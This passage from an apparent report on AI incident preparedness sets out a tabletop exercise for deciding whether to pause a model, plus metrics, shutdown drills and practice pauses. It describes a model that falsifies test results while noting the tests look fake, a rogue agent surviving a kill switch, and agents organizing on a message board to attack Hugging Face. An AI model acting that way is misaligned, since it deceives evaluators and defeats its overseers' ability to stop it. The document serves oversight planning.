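|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | The facilitator explains the rules | Each writes down the chance that the newest model is dangerously misaligned |
| 9.20 | The model has finished training and does a week of research engineering overnight | Whether researchers may use it, and who can allow that |
| 10.00 | Auditors report that it falsified results in some tests, though its reasoning often mentions that the test looked fake | Whether to carry on, stop for a few days, or pause until a stated condition is met |
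| 10.45 | A rival releases an equally strong model, and the sales team wants to launch this week | Whether the earlier decision still holds |
| 11.15 | A journalist has the safety team's memo and will publish at noon. An official phones | Whom to tell, in what order, and what to say |
| 11.45 | None | A written vote, with a restart condition if they choose to stop |
| 12.00 | None | What to fix, in an hour's review |

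Suppose the bad audit raises the players' estimate of the risk from 20 to 33 per cent, as in the earlier example of a test that careless aligned models also fail. If they think a miss is five times as bad as a needless pause, they should pause at any risk above 17 per cent.

The rival's release adds no evidence about the model, but it can increase the loss from pausing. If that loss doubles, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or 29 per cent, and they should still pause. If it triples, the threshold rises to 38 per cent and they should carry on. The facilitator should ask each player which number the news changed. Anyone whose estimate of the danger fell because a competitor launched a product has made a mistake, which is much easier to point out in a rehearsal than during a real decision.

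The leak makes the group decide by a deadline that someone else has set, which may be realistic. OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* relays a New York Times report from June 2026 that the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest model. If that report is right, the four hours suggested earlier for convening the deciding group would have been too long, and a deputy would have had to act alone. A later session could use that order as an inject.

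Some sessions should end with a false alarm. American nuclear regulators require plants to vary their scenarios and include some with little or no release of radioactive material, so that crews don't learn to expect a disaster every time. If the model always turns out to be dangerous, leaders will learn to say "pause" in exercises, where it is easy because pausing has no real consequences.

### What to measure

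| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Time to convene | Phone the group without warning, one weekend, and record when enough members have answered |
| Time to decide | Record the time from the start of the meeting to a written decision |
| Facts that reached the group | Give ten facts to ten different people and count how many came up before the vote |
| Hidden disagreement | Compare each player's private vote with what they said aloud |
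| Time to notify | Record when each outside body on the list had a named person's reply |
| Reach of a stop order | In a live drill, record when the last job ended and how many kept running |
| Repairs | At the next exercise, count the old faults that come back |

Experiments that Garold Stasser and William Titus began in 1985 show why counting facts matters. Their groups talked mostly about what every member already knew, and often missed the best option when the evidence for it was divided among the members. In July 2026, responders at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not.

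Speed alone is a poor measure of a group's performance, because a group that votes in ten minutes without hearing from the auditors has done badly. The organizers should therefore report the times beside the number of facts.

### Stopping real machines

In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, released faulty software that sent huge numbers of unwanted orders to the stock market. Staff had no tested way to stop it. They removed the new code from their servers, which made matters worse because it reactivated the old code that was causing the fault. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

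AI developers could make a similar discovery. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions an incident in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. Even a switch that almost always works may not be enough, because a shutdown order that reaches 99.9 per cent of 30,000 agents leaves 30 running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started organizing on their new message board when it had only a few dozen members.

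Live drills are cheap by comparison. If a cluster is worth $300,000 an hour, as assumed earlier, stopping everything for half an hour costs $150,000 in idle chips. Four such drills a year would take two hours, or about 0.02 per cent of the cluster's time, though restarting would add to that. Netflix goes further with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's servers at random in working hours so that engineers have to build services that keep running when servers fail.

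A drill can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which operators had disabled some of its protective systems. A developer should start by drilling on a single experiment, work up to a fleet of agents, and never switch off one safeguard to test another.

### Short real pauses as practice

No exercise can reproduce the stakes of a real pause, when researchers lose time they wanted, managers ask for exceptions, and staff discover which projects depend on the halted model. Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with capability research. This gives the company repeated experience of pausing in ordinary times, and Lifland values the wait partly as practice. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that promise is more credible if the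 company has stopped something before.

A real pause can also help a developer find faults that it wouldn't find in a tabletop discussion. The Straits Times reports Amodei's claim that delaying Anthropic's next model helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company hasn't said how many were serious.

But the 14-day rule gives little practice at the hardest decisions. The wait starts automatically when training ends, so nobody has to weigh a doubtful audit or overrule the head of research. Staff don't yet rely on the new model, so they never practise withdrawing one that does half their work. And if every wait ends on day 14, people will expect holds to end on schedule.

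OpenAI had to do the harder kind twice, and it resumed its work faster the second time. Practice may have helped, but the September incident was also smaller, and OpenAI had already done much of the security work.

Practice pauses can also use up goodwill, and staff who think one was pointless may resist the next. In many countries the first Covid-19 lockdowns had wide support and later ones had less, partly because people had experienced the hardship they caused. The company should therefore report to staff what it learned from each pause, including when it learned nothing.

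A developer could run a drill during a waiting period. Once a year, on day ten of the wait, the embedded evaluators would present an invented but plausible audit result, labelled as a drill, and the deciding group would have to choose whether to extend the wait. The group should then actually extend it by three days, so that everyone has seen a wait run past its planned end. If the new model speeds up research by half, the three extra days would set research back by about one day.
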